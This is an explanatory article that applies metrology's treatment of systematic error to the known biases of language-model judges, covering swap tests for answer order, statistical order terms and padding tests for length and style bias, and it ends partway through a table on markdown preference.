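# Correcting the known biases of language-model judges as instrument errors

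## Language-model judges and how metrology treats a known error

A language-model judge is a large language model that grades or compares the answers of other models, following written instructions. Researchers and developers use judges to score chat assistants, to rank competing models and to count how often a model gives dangerous help. The verdicts stand in for those of human graders, but they contain errors, some of them well known. Judges respond to the order in which two answers appear, to length, to presentation, and to whether they wrote the answer themselves. Metrology, the science of measurement, has a settled procedure for a known error in an instrument. Metrologists find the cause and remove it if they can. Otherwise, they measure the error, subtract it and state how uncertain the result still is.

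### How a judge works

Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the judging process as a formula:

E ← P(x ⊕ C)

Here x is the material to grade, C is its context (mostly the prompt with its grading criteria), ⊕ is the way of joining the two, P is the language model, and E is the resulting evaluation, which can be a score, a choice, a label or a sentence. The measuring instrument is therefore the model together with its prompt and layout, so changing the prompt makes a different instrument with its own errors.

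Judges work in two main formats. In single-answer judging, the judge grades one answer, say from 1 to 10 or as a yes or no. In pairwise judging, it picks the better of two answers to the same question or declares a tie. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) described the trade-off in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. Single grades can miss subtle differences between two answers, and they probably shift more than pairwise results do when the judge model changes. Pairwise judging is harder to scale because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Their MT-bench test had 80 questions and six models, so one pass over every pair takes 1,200 comparisons (15 pairs × 80 questions), against 480 single grades. Twenty models would require 15,200 comparisons or 1,600 single grades.

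Either format can include a reference answer. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4, then the strongest judge, ten mathematics questions, each with its two answers in both orders. With the default prompt, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 cases. When it first solved each problem separately and was then given its own solution as a reference, the number fell to 3.

The main argument for using language-model judges is that expert grading is slow and expensive. Older automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words an answer shares with a reference text, are cheap but miss most of what makes an open-ended answer good. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of the comparisons where neither side declared a tie, while the experts agreed with each other on 81%.

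Zheng and colleagues studied helpfulness and wrote that they had largely neglected safety. Safety evaluators have since adopted language-model judges at a scale that human graders could not match. For the audit in *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), two judges labelled more than 7.1 million prompt–response pairs. They produced about 14.3 million labels, which would take one person roughly 120 years of full-time work at one minute per label. The auditors chose judges over rule-based classifiers because rules handle soft refusals and partial assistance badly. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), one judge decided whether each response refused a harmful request and whether it gave usable harmful content. A human annotator labelled 185 responses without seeing the judge's labels. On whether a response gave usable harmful content, the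 two agreed at a Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 for complete agreement) of 0.92 in English and 0.82 in Chinese. But *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges were less reliable on subjective criteria and on nuanced or regulated kinds of harm.

### Four biases and their names

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. Verbosity bias is a tendency to favour longer answers more than their content merits. Style bias is a tendency to favour answers for their presentation, such as lists or a confident tone, more than their content merits. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own answers, or those of related models, above what their quality merits.

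Zheng and colleagues examined three of the four biases in language-model judges. Position bias was already known from human decision-making and other areas of machine learning, and a 1984 article that they cite has the term in its title. They called self-preference "self-enhancement bias", a term from research on social cognition. To test for position bias, they swapped the order of two similar answers, and only GPT-4 gave the same verdict in more than 60% of cases. To test for verbosity bias, they padded numbered lists with rephrased copies of the same items. Two of the three judges preferred the padded version in 91% of cases, and GPT-4 did in 9%. They reached no conclusion on self-enhancement. GPT-4 and Claude-v1 gave their own answers higher win rates than humans did, but they also favoured some other models, and there was little data. Zheng and colleagues explained that a controlled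 test was hard to build because one cannot easily rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality. They did not list style as a bias.

The sizes of these biases have changed a great deal since 2023. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found that position bias had almost disappeared from the five 2026 judges it tested, but all five still showed verbosity bias. Judges that grade images as well as text lag behind. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found them sensitive to order, padding and whether the judge had written the answer itself. A correction worked out for an older judge may therefore be the wrong size, or correct for a bias that no longer exists.

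### Random and systematic error

The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), made up of eight international organisations, maintains the standard vocabulary of measurement. It defines random error as the component of measurement error that varies unpredictably in repeated measurements, and systematic error as the component that "remains constant or varies in a predictable manner". Systematic error is commonly called bias.

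Suppose human graders would give a model's answers an average of 6.0 out of 10. A judge is too generous by 0.8 points on average, and its individual verdicts scatter around 6.8 with a standard deviation of 2.0. The uncertainty in the average due to this scatter is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of verdicts. For simplicity, assume the average is exactly 6.8 each time.

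| Verdicts | Uncertainty from scatter | Average ± 2 uncertainties | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.50 | 5.8 to 7.8 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 6.4 to 7.2 | 0.82 |
| 400 | 0.10 | 6.6 to 7.0 | 0.81 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 6.76 to 6.84 | 0.80 |

The last column combines the scatter and the bias as the square root of the sum of their squares, which never falls below 0.8. The interval in the third column does shrink as verdicts are added, which makes the result more misleading, because the interval contains the correct value of 6.0 with 16 verdicts but not with 100.

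Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, found this pattern in real judges. Twelve judges each graded 977 Portuguese exam essays three times, on a scale from 0 to 1000. One or two gradings were enough to make a judge's scores reproducible, but the judges differed in severity by up to 219 points. Averaging the repeats made the scores more precise without removing their bias, and the judges remained less accurate than a second trained human.

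Using several judges helps only with errors that differ between them. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), judges' ratings of a model's verbosity correlated with the raw length of its responses at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for human raters. Judges that share this bias would agree closely with one another even though their ratings were biased.

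### Influence quantities

An influence quantity is something other than the property being measured that changes the reading. JCGM's entry on *influence quantity* gives the example of a micrometer measuring the length of a rod. The micrometer's temperature is an influence quantity because it changes the reading without changing the rod. The rod's temperature is not, because the rod gets longer as it warms, and its temperature can be part of the definition of the length being measured.

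Answer order resembles the temperature of the micrometer. Swapping two answers changes neither of them, so any effect on the verdict is an error. Length is closer to the temperature of the rod, because adding words changes the answer itself and sometimes improves it. Calling a judge's preference for length an error therefore requires first specifying what quality means and how much length it allows for.

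How exact the specification must be depends on the accuracy required. In JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), which metrologists know as the Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement, or GUM, the example is a steel bar about one metre long. Anyone who wants its length to the micrometre must state the temperature and pressure at which the length holds; for the nearest millimetre there is no need. (The GUM has a broader definition of influence quantity that covers the rod's temperature too.)

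### The rule on corrections

Under the GUM, when an influence quantity has a recognised systematic effect on a result, the metrologist quantifies the effect and, if it is significant relative to the required accuracy, applies a correction. JCGM defines a correction as "compensation for an estimated systematic effect". It can be an amount to add, a factor or an entry in a table. JCGM assumes that anyone who reports a result has made every effort to find significant systematic effects and has corrected the result for all those recognised.

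The correction has its own uncertainty. JCGM's example is a voltmeter, which draws a little current and so lowers the voltage it measures. One can calculate the loss from the resistances of the meter and the circuit and add it back. But both resistances come from other measurements, so their uncertainty carries over into the corrected voltage.

For a judge with an additive bias, the corrected score y and its uncertainty u(y) are

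y = x − b

u(y)² = s²/n + u(b)²

where x is the raw average, b the estimated bias, s the standard deviation of single verdicts, n their number and u(b) the uncertainty of the bias estimate. The second line holds when the errors in x and b are independent. Take the generous judge again, and suppose that humans have also graded 100 other answers of the same kind. On this calibration set the judge scores 0.8 points above the humans on average, and the differences have a standard deviation of 1.5, so u(b) = 1.5/√100 = 0.15. With 400 verdicts the corrected score is 6.8 − 0.8 = 6.0, and its uncertainty is √(0.10² + 0.15²) = 0.18. The corrected interval, 5.6 to 6.4, is wider than the raw one, and it is in the right place.

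With 10,000 verdicts, the uncertainty is still 0.15. Nearly all of it now comes from the correction, and only more human grades can reduce it.

An unrecognised effect adds to the error of the result but, as JCGM points out, cannot be included in the stated uncertainty. The figure 0.18 covers the over-scoring found in the calibration set, but it would not cover a tendency to overrate some phrasing that none of those 100 answers used.

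The GUM remains in force. At its January 2026 meeting, recorded in *28th Meeting* (2026), the JCGM had one amendment in final circulation, on a technical point about non-linear models. The group that maintains the guide had also held a workshop on artificial intelligence, which concluded, among other things, that metrological principles are valuable for assuring the quality of AI results.

### Deciding whether to correct

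The GUM gives a general rule, but a laboratory with a biased method needs more practical guidance. Eurachem, a European network for quality in chemical analysis, published a decision procedure in 2017 in *Treatment of an observed bias*. The procedure is written for chemists, but a ruler and a kitchen balance are enough to explain it.

A ruler whose first millimetre has worn away reads 1 mm too long for every object measured from that end. To check whether this bias is significant, the owner measures a steel block of exactly 100 mm ten times. If the readings average 101.0 mm with an uncertainty of 0.1 mm, the bias is ten times its uncertainty and clearly real. If they average 100.1 mm with the same uncertainty, the owner can't tell whether the ruler is biased. The bias must also be large enough to matter for the job. An error of 1 mm is negligible when cutting firewood but large when fitting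 a drawer. Eurachem sees no point in pursuing a small bias, since removing or correcting it takes effort. The judge's bias of 0.8 points is more than five times its uncertainty of 0.15, and it matters a great deal if it favours only one of two models that differ by 0.3.

If the bias does matter, the best remedy is to change the method so that it removes the bias. Someone with the worn ruler can measure from the 10 mm mark and subtract 10 mm from the reading. The old remedy for a balance with slightly unequal arms is to weigh the object in the left pan, then in the right, and average the two results. The close equivalent in pairwise judging is to show the judge the two answers in both orders. None of these remedies requires knowing how large the bias was.

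When changing the method is impossible or impractical, the person measuring has to check whether a correction is allowed, because some regulations require one and others forbid it. Whether a method is biased also depends on how the quantity is defined. Eurachem notes that when the method itself defines the quantity, the method's bias is zero by definition. For example, a benchmark can define its score as the win rate that one particular judge awards with one particular prompt, and the judge has no bias relative to that definition. The judge is biased when people read the score as evidence of what careful humans would say, as they nearly always do.

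Whether a correction works for new measurements depends on the cause of the bias. Suppose a balance reads 2 g too high when tested with a steel weight. Subtracting 2 g is right if the cause is old flour on the pan, but it makes the reading for an apple wrong if the cause is a magnet underneath pulling on the steel. For this reason, Eurachem does not generally recommend correcting a bias of unknown cause. Similarly, a judge may score a model's answers above their human grades because the answers are long or because the judge is related to that model. A fixed subtraction works in either case until a new version of the model writes shorter answers, after which it would be wrong if length caused the bias.

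The estimate of the bias must also be reliable. Estimating a balance's bias takes several weighings against good reference weights, and Eurachem warns that a correction based on an unreliable estimate can increase the uncertainty of the result. The errors in reference weights are small enough to ignore, but the reference values for a judge are human labels, which contain errors. In *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026), two human annotators agreed at a kappa of only 0.395, slightly below the 0.405 to 0.469 between humans and judge. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), agreement on the hardest labelling question was 0.54 between humans and 0.52 between human and judge.

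A correction must also hold for everything within the method's scope. The worn end adds 1 mm to any length, so the right correction is a subtraction. Heat stretches a ruler's whole scale, so the error grows with the length and the right correction is a factor. If the owner of the worn ruler tests it only on the 100 mm block and reads 101 mm, they might conclude that it reads 1% too high. A board of exactly one metre then reads 1,001 mm, and dividing by 1.01 gives 991 mm, which increases the error from 1 mm to 9 mm. Similarly, a judge that is 0.8 points too generous on average could be 1.6 points too generous on poor answers and exact on good ones. Subtracting 0.8 from every grade would then leave the poor answers 0.8 points too high and the good ones 0.8 points too low.

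Finally, Eurachem's criterion is that correcting a bias must add less uncertainty than leaving it in. As a rough rule, u(b) should be smaller than the bias itself. For the generous judge, four labelled answers would just be enough, since 1.5/√4 = 0.75. A bias of 0.1 points would need more than 225 labelled answers. With fewer, the raw score is the better estimate. A laboratory that leaves a significant bias uncorrected still has to decide how to report it.

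### Judges as measuring instruments

A few researchers have begun to treat judges explicitly as instruments. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, write each version of a judge as a measurement function whose zero point, ordering of answers and resolution can change when a new release replaces it. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, take their tools from educational testing. Item response theory explains an exam result by the pupil's ability, which nobody can observe directly, together with properties of the exam question. Choi and colleagues put the answer under evaluation in the place of the pupil and the wording of the judge's prompt in the place of the question. The probability that the judge, with prompt p, gives answer j a score of at least k is

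P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − β)))

where θ is the unobserved quality of answer j, β is the quality at which a score of k or more becomes as likely as not with prompt p, and α measures how sharply the scores respond to quality under that prompt.

They ran seven judges, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with an original prompt and three trivially altered copies, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with synonyms. Such changes should barely affect a good instrument. They checked whether the spread of θ within each score varied by less than 10% from prompt to prompt, and whether at least 70% of the variance in θ reflected real differences between answers rather than estimation noise.

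No judge passed both checks on every criterion. GPT-4o did well on the relevance of summaries, with a variation of 5% and a reliability of 0.92, but badly on the naturalness of dialogue, with a variation of 28% and a reliability of 0.57. More detailed instructions and a request to reason step by step cut its variation on naturalness to 1%, but made it worse at judging whether a reply was grounded in the given facts, where reliability fell from 0.71 to 0.49. Changing the method can reduce one error and increase another, so the new method needs to be retested on every criterion.

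These two checks cannot detect a bias that is the same under all four prompts. Choi and colleagues estimate θ from the judge's own scores under those prompts, so a steady bias toward long answers becomes part of the estimated quality. Weighing an object four times on one balance likewise fails to reveal a constant error in the balance. Only their separate comparison with human ratings can reveal a systematic error, and its results differed between text and images. For the coherence of summaries, every judge's estimate of quality rose with the human score, though at a different rate, which a change of scale can correct. For the perceptual quality of edited images, some estimates flattened out or fell as the human score rose. Rescaling cannot correct this, because the judge gives the same reading to answers that humans grade differently. Even on the text tasks, the correlation with human scores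 for single answers was only 0.2 to 0.5, so a rescaled judge's scores would still differ from human scores on many individual answers.

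## Measuring and cancelling the effect of answer order

Answer order is the easiest influence quantity to test, because the evaluator only has to swap the two answers and ask the judge again.

### The swap test

The swap test shows the judge each pair of answers twice, once in each order. If the judge has to choose a winner, it can pick the same answer both times, whichever answer comes first both times, or whichever comes second both times.

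| Result over the two orders | Pairs | Verdicts for the first slot |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer wins twice | 62 | 62 |
| Second slot wins twice | 30 | 0 |
| First slot wins twice | 8 | 16 |
| Total | 100 | 78 of 200 |

When the same answer wins in both orders, each slot wins once. The first slot therefore wins 39% of this judge's verdicts, compared with about 50% for a judge without position bias. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) measures position bias as the distance from 50%, which is 0.11 for this judge, and reports values from 0.002 to 0.192 across 21 judges on MT-Bench.

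Some flips are noise. A judge that chose at random would flip half of its pairs, but it would favour both slots equally, and chance would produce a split as uneven as 30 to 8 only about once in 2,000 tests. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested three judges on 1,120 pairs in both orders. The verdicts conflicted in 25% of pairs for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44% for Qwen3 4B and 76% for Llama 3 8B. Choosing at random between win, loss and tie, regardless of slot, would produce conflicts in at most 67% of pairs, so noise cannot explain the result for Llama 3 8B.

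Repeating a question without swapping the answers separates noise from bias more directly. In *Judging the Judges*, an early large study with 15 judges, 22 tasks and more than 150,000 verdicts, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested both repetition and swapping. When they repeated the same MT-Bench prompts, Claude 3 Opus gave its most common verdict 95% of the time. When they swapped the answers, it kept the same winner in only 70% of pairs. The best judges, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept the same winner in 82%.

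Shi and colleagues also scored the direction of the bias, from −1 (the first slot always wins) to +1 (the second slot always wins). Their formula simplifies to the share of pairs that the second slot wins twice minus the share that the first slot wins twice. For the judge in the table, this is 0.30 − 0.08 = +0.22.

The cause of position bias is unclear. Zheng and colleagues, whose judges mostly favoured the answer shown first, suspected the training data or the models' left-to-right reading. Eurachem warns against subtracting a bias of unknown cause, but evaluators can design the comparison to cancel it without knowing the cause.

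### Averaging over both orders

Suppose that model X wins 40 of the 62 stable pairs. If the evaluator always shows X first, X also wins the 8 pairs in which the first slot wins twice, and scores 48%. If the evaluator always shows X second, X instead wins the 30 pairs in which the second slot wins twice, and scores 70%. X therefore looks slightly worse than Y or much better, depending on an order that the evaluator may have chosen without noticing.

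X scores 59% when averaged over both orders. Each flipped pair gives one win to X and one to Y, so neither model gains from its slot. The evaluator doesn't have to estimate the bias and subtract it, so the result has no uncertainty from such an estimate.

Metrologists use a version of this remedy, called double weighing, to correct for a balance with unequal arms. If the left arm is 100 mm long and the right arm 101 mm, a 200 g object in the left pan balances 198.02 g in the right, and the same object in the right pan balances 202.00 g in the left. The first reading is the true mass divided by the ratio of the arms, and the second is the true mass multiplied by it. The ratio cancels when the two readings are multiplied, so the square root of their product is 200 g. The ordinary average is 200.01 g, which is close enough for most purposes.

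*DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a method for combining the verdicts of many judges with a few human ones, models the effect of order in the same form. It assumes that appearing first multiplies an answer's odds of winning (the probability of winning divided by that of losing) by a fixed factor, and that appearing second divides them by the same factor. The factor therefore cancels in the geometric mean of the two odds. For X, the odds are 48/52 = 0.92 and 70/30 = 2.33. Their geometric mean is 1.47, which corresponds to a win rate of 59.5%, half a percentage point above the ordinary average of the two win rates.

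The two averages differ more when the bias is stronger. If a judge gives X 95% of wins when X is first and 27% when it is second, the ordinary average is 61% and the geometric mean gives 73%. Cai and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the ordinary average is always closer to 50% than the geometric mean unless the two models are equal. They also prove that it never puts the wrong model ahead, so it is safe to use for deciding which of two models is better. However, it understates the size of the lead, and by different amounts for judges with different position biases.

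Swapping the order of the answers does not correct other biases. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had cheap judges pick the five best answers from pools of 30, half of them padded with empty elaboration. A majority vote over both orders found 61% of the best answers, the same share as without the swap, because the judges still preferred the padded ones.

### Variants and their costs

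Many evaluators score a flipped pair as a tie, as Shi and colleagues did. If a tie counts as half a win and the judge must choose a winner, this gives the same 59% as averaging the two orders. Leaving out the flipped pairs gives 40 of 62, or 65%, which describes only the questions on which the judge had a firm preference. If the judge may also declare ties, averaging and the tie rule differ slightly. A pair that X wins in one order and ties in the other scores 0.75 for X under averaging and 0.5 under the tie rule.

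Recording only the judge's verdict in each order discards information about how strongly it leaned. Suppose the judge gives X a 90% probability of being better when X is second and 45% when it is first. The verdicts conflict and make a tie, but the average probability is 67.5%, a clear preference for X. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025, *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*) compared the average of a judge's probability distribution with its single most likely verdict, using both orders for pairwise judging. The average was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases, which included both single-answer and pairwise judging. Taking the average requires access to the judge's output probabilities.

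Asking twice doubles the number of judge calls. Asking once, with the two answers in random order, avoids this and also gives 59% on average, but chance then decides who wins each flipped pair. The table below shows the uncertainty of X's score when the questions are a random sample and results follow the proportions of the worked example.

| Protocol | Judge calls | Uncertainty of X's score |
|---|---|---|
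| Both orders, 100 questions | 200 | 3.8 points |
| Random order, 100 questions | 100 | 4.9 points |
| Random order, 200 questions | 200 | 3.5 points |

When questions are plentiful and answers are easy to generate, using the second call on a new question is slightly better than repeating the first question with the answers swapped. On a fixed benchmark, asking in both orders is better. Randomizing the order also leaves each verdict biased, which matters if someone uses the verdicts one by one, for instance to choose training data.

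A third option is to train the judge on every training pair in both orders, with the same answer marked as the winner, so that an answer's position doesn't predict the label. After training, one call per pair may be enough. But the developer must be able to fine-tune the model, the retrained judge needs full testing again, and training may not remove the bias completely. Shi and colleagues list incomplete removal and new biases among the faults of earlier remedies, and note that some methods need access to the model's internals and so don't work on closed models.

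When the judge picks the best of three or more answers, two orders aren't enough to put every answer in every position. Shi and colleagues rotated lists of three so that each answer appeared once in each position, which takes three calls per list. GPT-4o picked the same winner in every order for 68% of lists, compared with 76% of pairs. GPT-3.5 Turbo did so for 34% of lists, compared with 70% of pairs.

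### Estimating the order effect

Sometimes the verdicts already exist in one order only, or nobody can afford to ask again. The evaluator can then estimate the effect of order and remove it. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which ranks competitors from the results of paired contests. Each model i has an ability s_i, and the log-odds that it beats model j equal the difference in ability. With a term for order, the model becomes

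log-odds(i beats j) = s_i − s_j + a·b

where a is +1 if i appears first and −1 if it appears second, and b is the judge's order term. A positive b favours the first slot, much as a home advantage favours the home team.

In the worked example, X's log-odds are −0.08 when it is first and 0.85 when it is second. Half their sum is the difference in ability, 0.38, and half their difference is the order effect, b = −0.46. Between two equal models, this judge would pick the second answer 61% of the time.

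The estimate of b is uncertain, a problem that swapping avoids. If the verdicts are independent, judging 100 pairs in both orders gives an uncertainty of about 0.15. That is good enough for a bias of −0.46, but it is about as large as the bias for a judge with b = −0.165. Cai and colleagues found in simulations that intervals were too narrow when they treated a judge's repeated verdicts on the same pair of models as independent. If the judge leans the same way on that pair each time for reasons the statistical model leaves out, more verdicts add less information than the formula assumes.

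### When the order term can be identified

If X always appears first against Y, the verdicts determine only the sum s_X − s_Y + b. A score of 48% fits equally well with a slightly weaker X and no position bias, or with a clearly stronger X that the judge marks down for appearing first. More verdicts in the same order cannot distinguish the two cases. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested this on simulated data with *BayesJudge*, a method that estimates the errors of human raters and judges together. Their estimate of the position bias stayed clearly wrong with one order but settled on the correct value with both.

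In principle, judging a single pair in both orders is enough to identify the order term, because subtracting the two log-odds cancels the models' abilities. Cai and colleagues give the general condition, in which each model is a point and each comparison is an arrow from the model whose answer is shown first to the one whose answer is shown second. The order term can be identified if the points are all connected and some closed loop has more arrows pointing one way round than the other.

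The order effect can be estimated from three models that are all compared with one another, even if each pair appears in one order only. This works because three arrows, each drawn from the model shown first to the model shown second, cannot split evenly between clockwise and counterclockwise. With only one order per pair, the estimate relies heavily on the assumption that differences in ability add up exactly, so that X's lead over Z equals X's lead over Y plus Y's lead over Z.

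The condition fails in a common design, where an evaluator compares several new models with several older baselines and always shows the new model first. Every loop alternates between new models and baselines, so its arrows alternate in direction and balance. Lowering the ability of every new model by 0.5 and raising b by 0.5 changes no predicted verdict. The ranking among the new models stays the same, but their lead over the baselines, which is probably what the evaluator wanted to measure, cannot be separated from position bias.

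Omitting the order term from an unbalanced tournament can give misleading results even when the condition is met. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (Katoch, Selby and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the MT-Bench data claude-v1 appeared far more often in the second slot than in the first, while llama-13b appeared far more often in the first. With b = −0.46, a model that appears second in 90% of its contests against equally good models wins 59% of them, the same score that X earned above by being better.

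Cai and colleagues tested the remedy on real verdicts from their five most order-sensitive judges. They kept every verdict in one order and only 5% of those with the answers swapped. With this data, a ranking model without the order term predicted human preferences much worse, while the predictions of the model with the term barely changed. The model with the term also stayed stable when they added eight artificial judges that picked the first answer 90% of the time regardless of content.

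### Estimates from 2026

Katoch and colleagues fitted a model to MT-Bench's pairwise verdicts and single-answer grades, with terms for order, answer length, and the judge's preference for models from its own provider. Their average order term was −0.165, which means the second of two equal answers wins 54% of the time. The printed 95% interval, −0.253 to +0.076, includes zero, but the plus sign is probably a misprint because an interval symmetric around the estimate would end near −0.077.

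The standard deviation between judges was 0.337, which is larger than the average. If the terms follow a normal distribution, nearly a third of judges favour the first slot, and subtracting the average would make their verdicts worse. This spread may not generalise, since Katoch and colleagues describe the pairwise data as judged by GPT-4 and do not say how many judges the figure covers. Their corrected ranking disagreed with the uncorrected one on about a tenth of model pairs (a Kendall rank correlation of 0.80), but they had also corrected it for length and provider.

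They conclude that random order cannot remove judge biases in expectation, because the direction of bias differs from judge to judge. This goes too far for position bias. Swapping or randomising the order within each judge cancels the advantage of whichever slot that judge prefers, though the pull toward 50% remains.

Zhang and colleagues estimated order terms for three judges on pairs of summaries from SummEval, a collection of machine-written news summaries with human quality scores. Each judge saw every pair in both orders at temperature 0, which removes most randomness from the output. Zhang and colleagues' term enters the log-odds twice, so it has to be doubled to match b. Xu and colleagues estimated order terms for the same three judges on answers built from true and false statements, also in both orders.

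| Judge | Published term, summaries | As b, summaries | b, factual answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.11 | −0.22 | −0.08 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.57 | −1.14 | −0.84 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −2.35 | −4.70 | +0.05 |

For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the estimated position bias on summaries is compatible with zero. GPT-4o-mini favoured the second slot in both studies. Claude Haiku 4.5 had hardly any position bias on factual answers, but on summaries the second slot won both times in 794 pairs and the first slot won both times in one. The two studies used different prompts and statistical assumptions, so small differences between the columns mean little, but the difference for Claude Haiku 4.5 is very large. Subtracting its bias on summaries from its verdicts on factual answers would have added nearly as much error as the correction was supposed to remove.

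GPT-4o-mini is not consistent either. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), it chose the first answer in most of its verdicts on 21 of 29 questions. This count shows position bias only if the answers in the first slot were no better than the others, but it points the opposite way from the two estimates in the table. In 2024, Shi and colleagues found that the direction changed with the task. On their scale from −1 to +1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.01 on MT-Bench and +0.22 on DevBench, a benchmark of software development, while GPT-4 scored +0.02 and −0.13.

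Xu and colleagues found order terms from −2.40 to +1.74 across 15 judges. Ten judges favoured the first slot and five the second. Cai and colleagues collected the largest set of swapped verdicts, over 410,000 from 21 judges on three collections of human preferences. Their fitted order terms also varied widely in size and sign, and broadly matched how often each judge changed its verdict when the answers were swapped. They left ties out of the fit, although a judge may declare ties more often in one order than in the other.

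Their model also assumes that each judge has one order term for all pairs. In a simulation where the order effect varied from pair to pair with a standard deviation of 1, the typical error in the estimated terms rose from 0.04 to 0.11, still far below the 0.68 from ignoring order. However, the simulation varied the effect within one task and did not apply an estimate from one task to another.

### Answers that are close in quality

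Position bias changes more verdicts when two answers are close in quality, even if the bias b stays the same. With b = −0.46, moving a model's answer from the first slot to the second raises its win rate against an equally good model from 39% to 61%. If the model is better than its opponent by 3 on the log-odds scale, the same move raises its win rate from 93% to 97%.

Shi and colleagues found this pattern for every judge and on both benchmarks, with many exceptions among individual comparisons. Their evidence is weaker than it looks because they measured the quality gap from the judge's own verdicts, as the distance of a model's win rate from 50%, counting each flipped pair as half a win. Every flipped pair therefore pulls the measured gap toward zero, and the gap can never exceed half the share of consistent pairs. Some of the relationship between flips and the quality gap thus follows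 from how the gap is calculated. A gap measured from human grades would not depend on the judge's flips.

The flip rate of a judge depends on the pairs used to measure it. Zheng and colleagues made their test pairs by asking GPT-3.5 the same question twice, so the answers were nearly equal and the test was close to a worst case. In Xu and colleagues' pools, by contrast, the best answers contained no false statements, and Claude Opus 4.8 found all five of the best answers in the one pool it judged, despite an order term of +1.36. An evaluator comparing two successive versions of the same model has pairs much more like Zheng's, and should measure the flip rate on their own pairs rather than take it from a benchmark with large differences between answers.

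## Measuring and adjusting for length and style

Swapping the order of two answers can't test for length or style bias. Changing an answer's length or style changes the answer itself, possibly for the better, so the evaluator first has to decide how much length and formatting should count.

### What should count as quality

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, write a judge's verdict as a function of three things:

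verdict = f(Q, Z, C)

Zhou and colleagues distinguish Q, how well each answer does the task, from Z, everything about the answers that is irrelevant to the task, and C, the context in which the judge sees them. They call a judge biased if changing Z or C systematically shifts its verdicts while Q stays the same. They call it a judgment error when the judge misestimates Q because it lacks knowledge or can't follow the reasoning. They put length and formatting in Z. In their example of length bias, a judge prefers a wordy claim that 0.11 is greater than 0.9 to a short, correct statement of the opposite.

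In that example the extra words are worthless. But suppose a user asks how to remove a wine stain, and the longer of two answers adds that the method damages wool. The warning belongs to Q, and it also makes the answer longer. The formula does not settle such cases. An evaluator who wants to predict which answer people would choose has to treat people's own liking for detail as part of what is being measured, but one who wants to know which model writes better answers of a given length does not.

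### Padded and truncated answers

The most direct test is to lengthen an answer without improving it and ask the judge to compare the two versions. Soumik (2026, *Judging the Judges*, not the 2024 paper of the same title by Shi and colleagues) built 50 such pairs. A language model expanded answers of about 64 words to about 178 words without adding facts, so an unbiased judge should declare a tie. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the longer answer minus the share in which it prefers the shorter one. Another 25 pairs compared a complete text of about 485 words with the same text cut to about 40% of its length.

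| Judge | Preference for the longer answer, padded pairs | Complete answer preferred, truncated pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 100% |

With 50 pairs, the standard error of a score in the middle column is up to 0.14. Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore have clear preferences, but Claude's lean toward shorter answers amounts to 6 pairs out of 50 and could be chance. Even so, a length correction estimated on Llama would clearly be wrong for Claude.

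The padding test assumes that filler leaves quality unchanged. If human readers find padded answers worse, the judge should prefer the shorter answer, and a judge with a measured bias of zero still overrates the padded one. Truncation relies on the missing text having been worth including. It can't reveal verbosity bias by itself, because a judge that only counted words would get a perfect score, but it is useful as a control. Claude and GPT-4o ignored or slightly penalized filler, and the truncated pairs show that they were not simply indifferent to length.

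The measured size of the bias also depends on the padding. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) added the same generic string to answers from LLMBar, a benchmark of pairs in which the worse answer looks attractive. The bias was 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B, a very small judge, and about 0.13 for the much stronger MiniMax models. Norman and colleagues found a bias of less than 0.011 for all their judges with a single pairwise rubric. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested single-answer judging by adding a few explanatory phrases to each answer. This raised Llama 3.1 8B's scores by 0.04 points out of 10 on school mathematics and by 0.32 on GPQA, another of the paper's nine question sets. A bias measured with one kind of padding is a poor basis for correcting judgments of answers that are long for other reasons.

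### The same content in another format

To test for style bias, Soumik presented the same content once as plain prose and once in markdown, the notation that produces headings, bullet points and bold text. The judges saw 50 such pairs in both orders. Two human annotators, including Soumik, also chose the version they would rather read in 30 of the pairs.

| Judge | Preference for markdown (−1 to +1) | Markdown chosen on the 30 pairs |
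|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | 73% |
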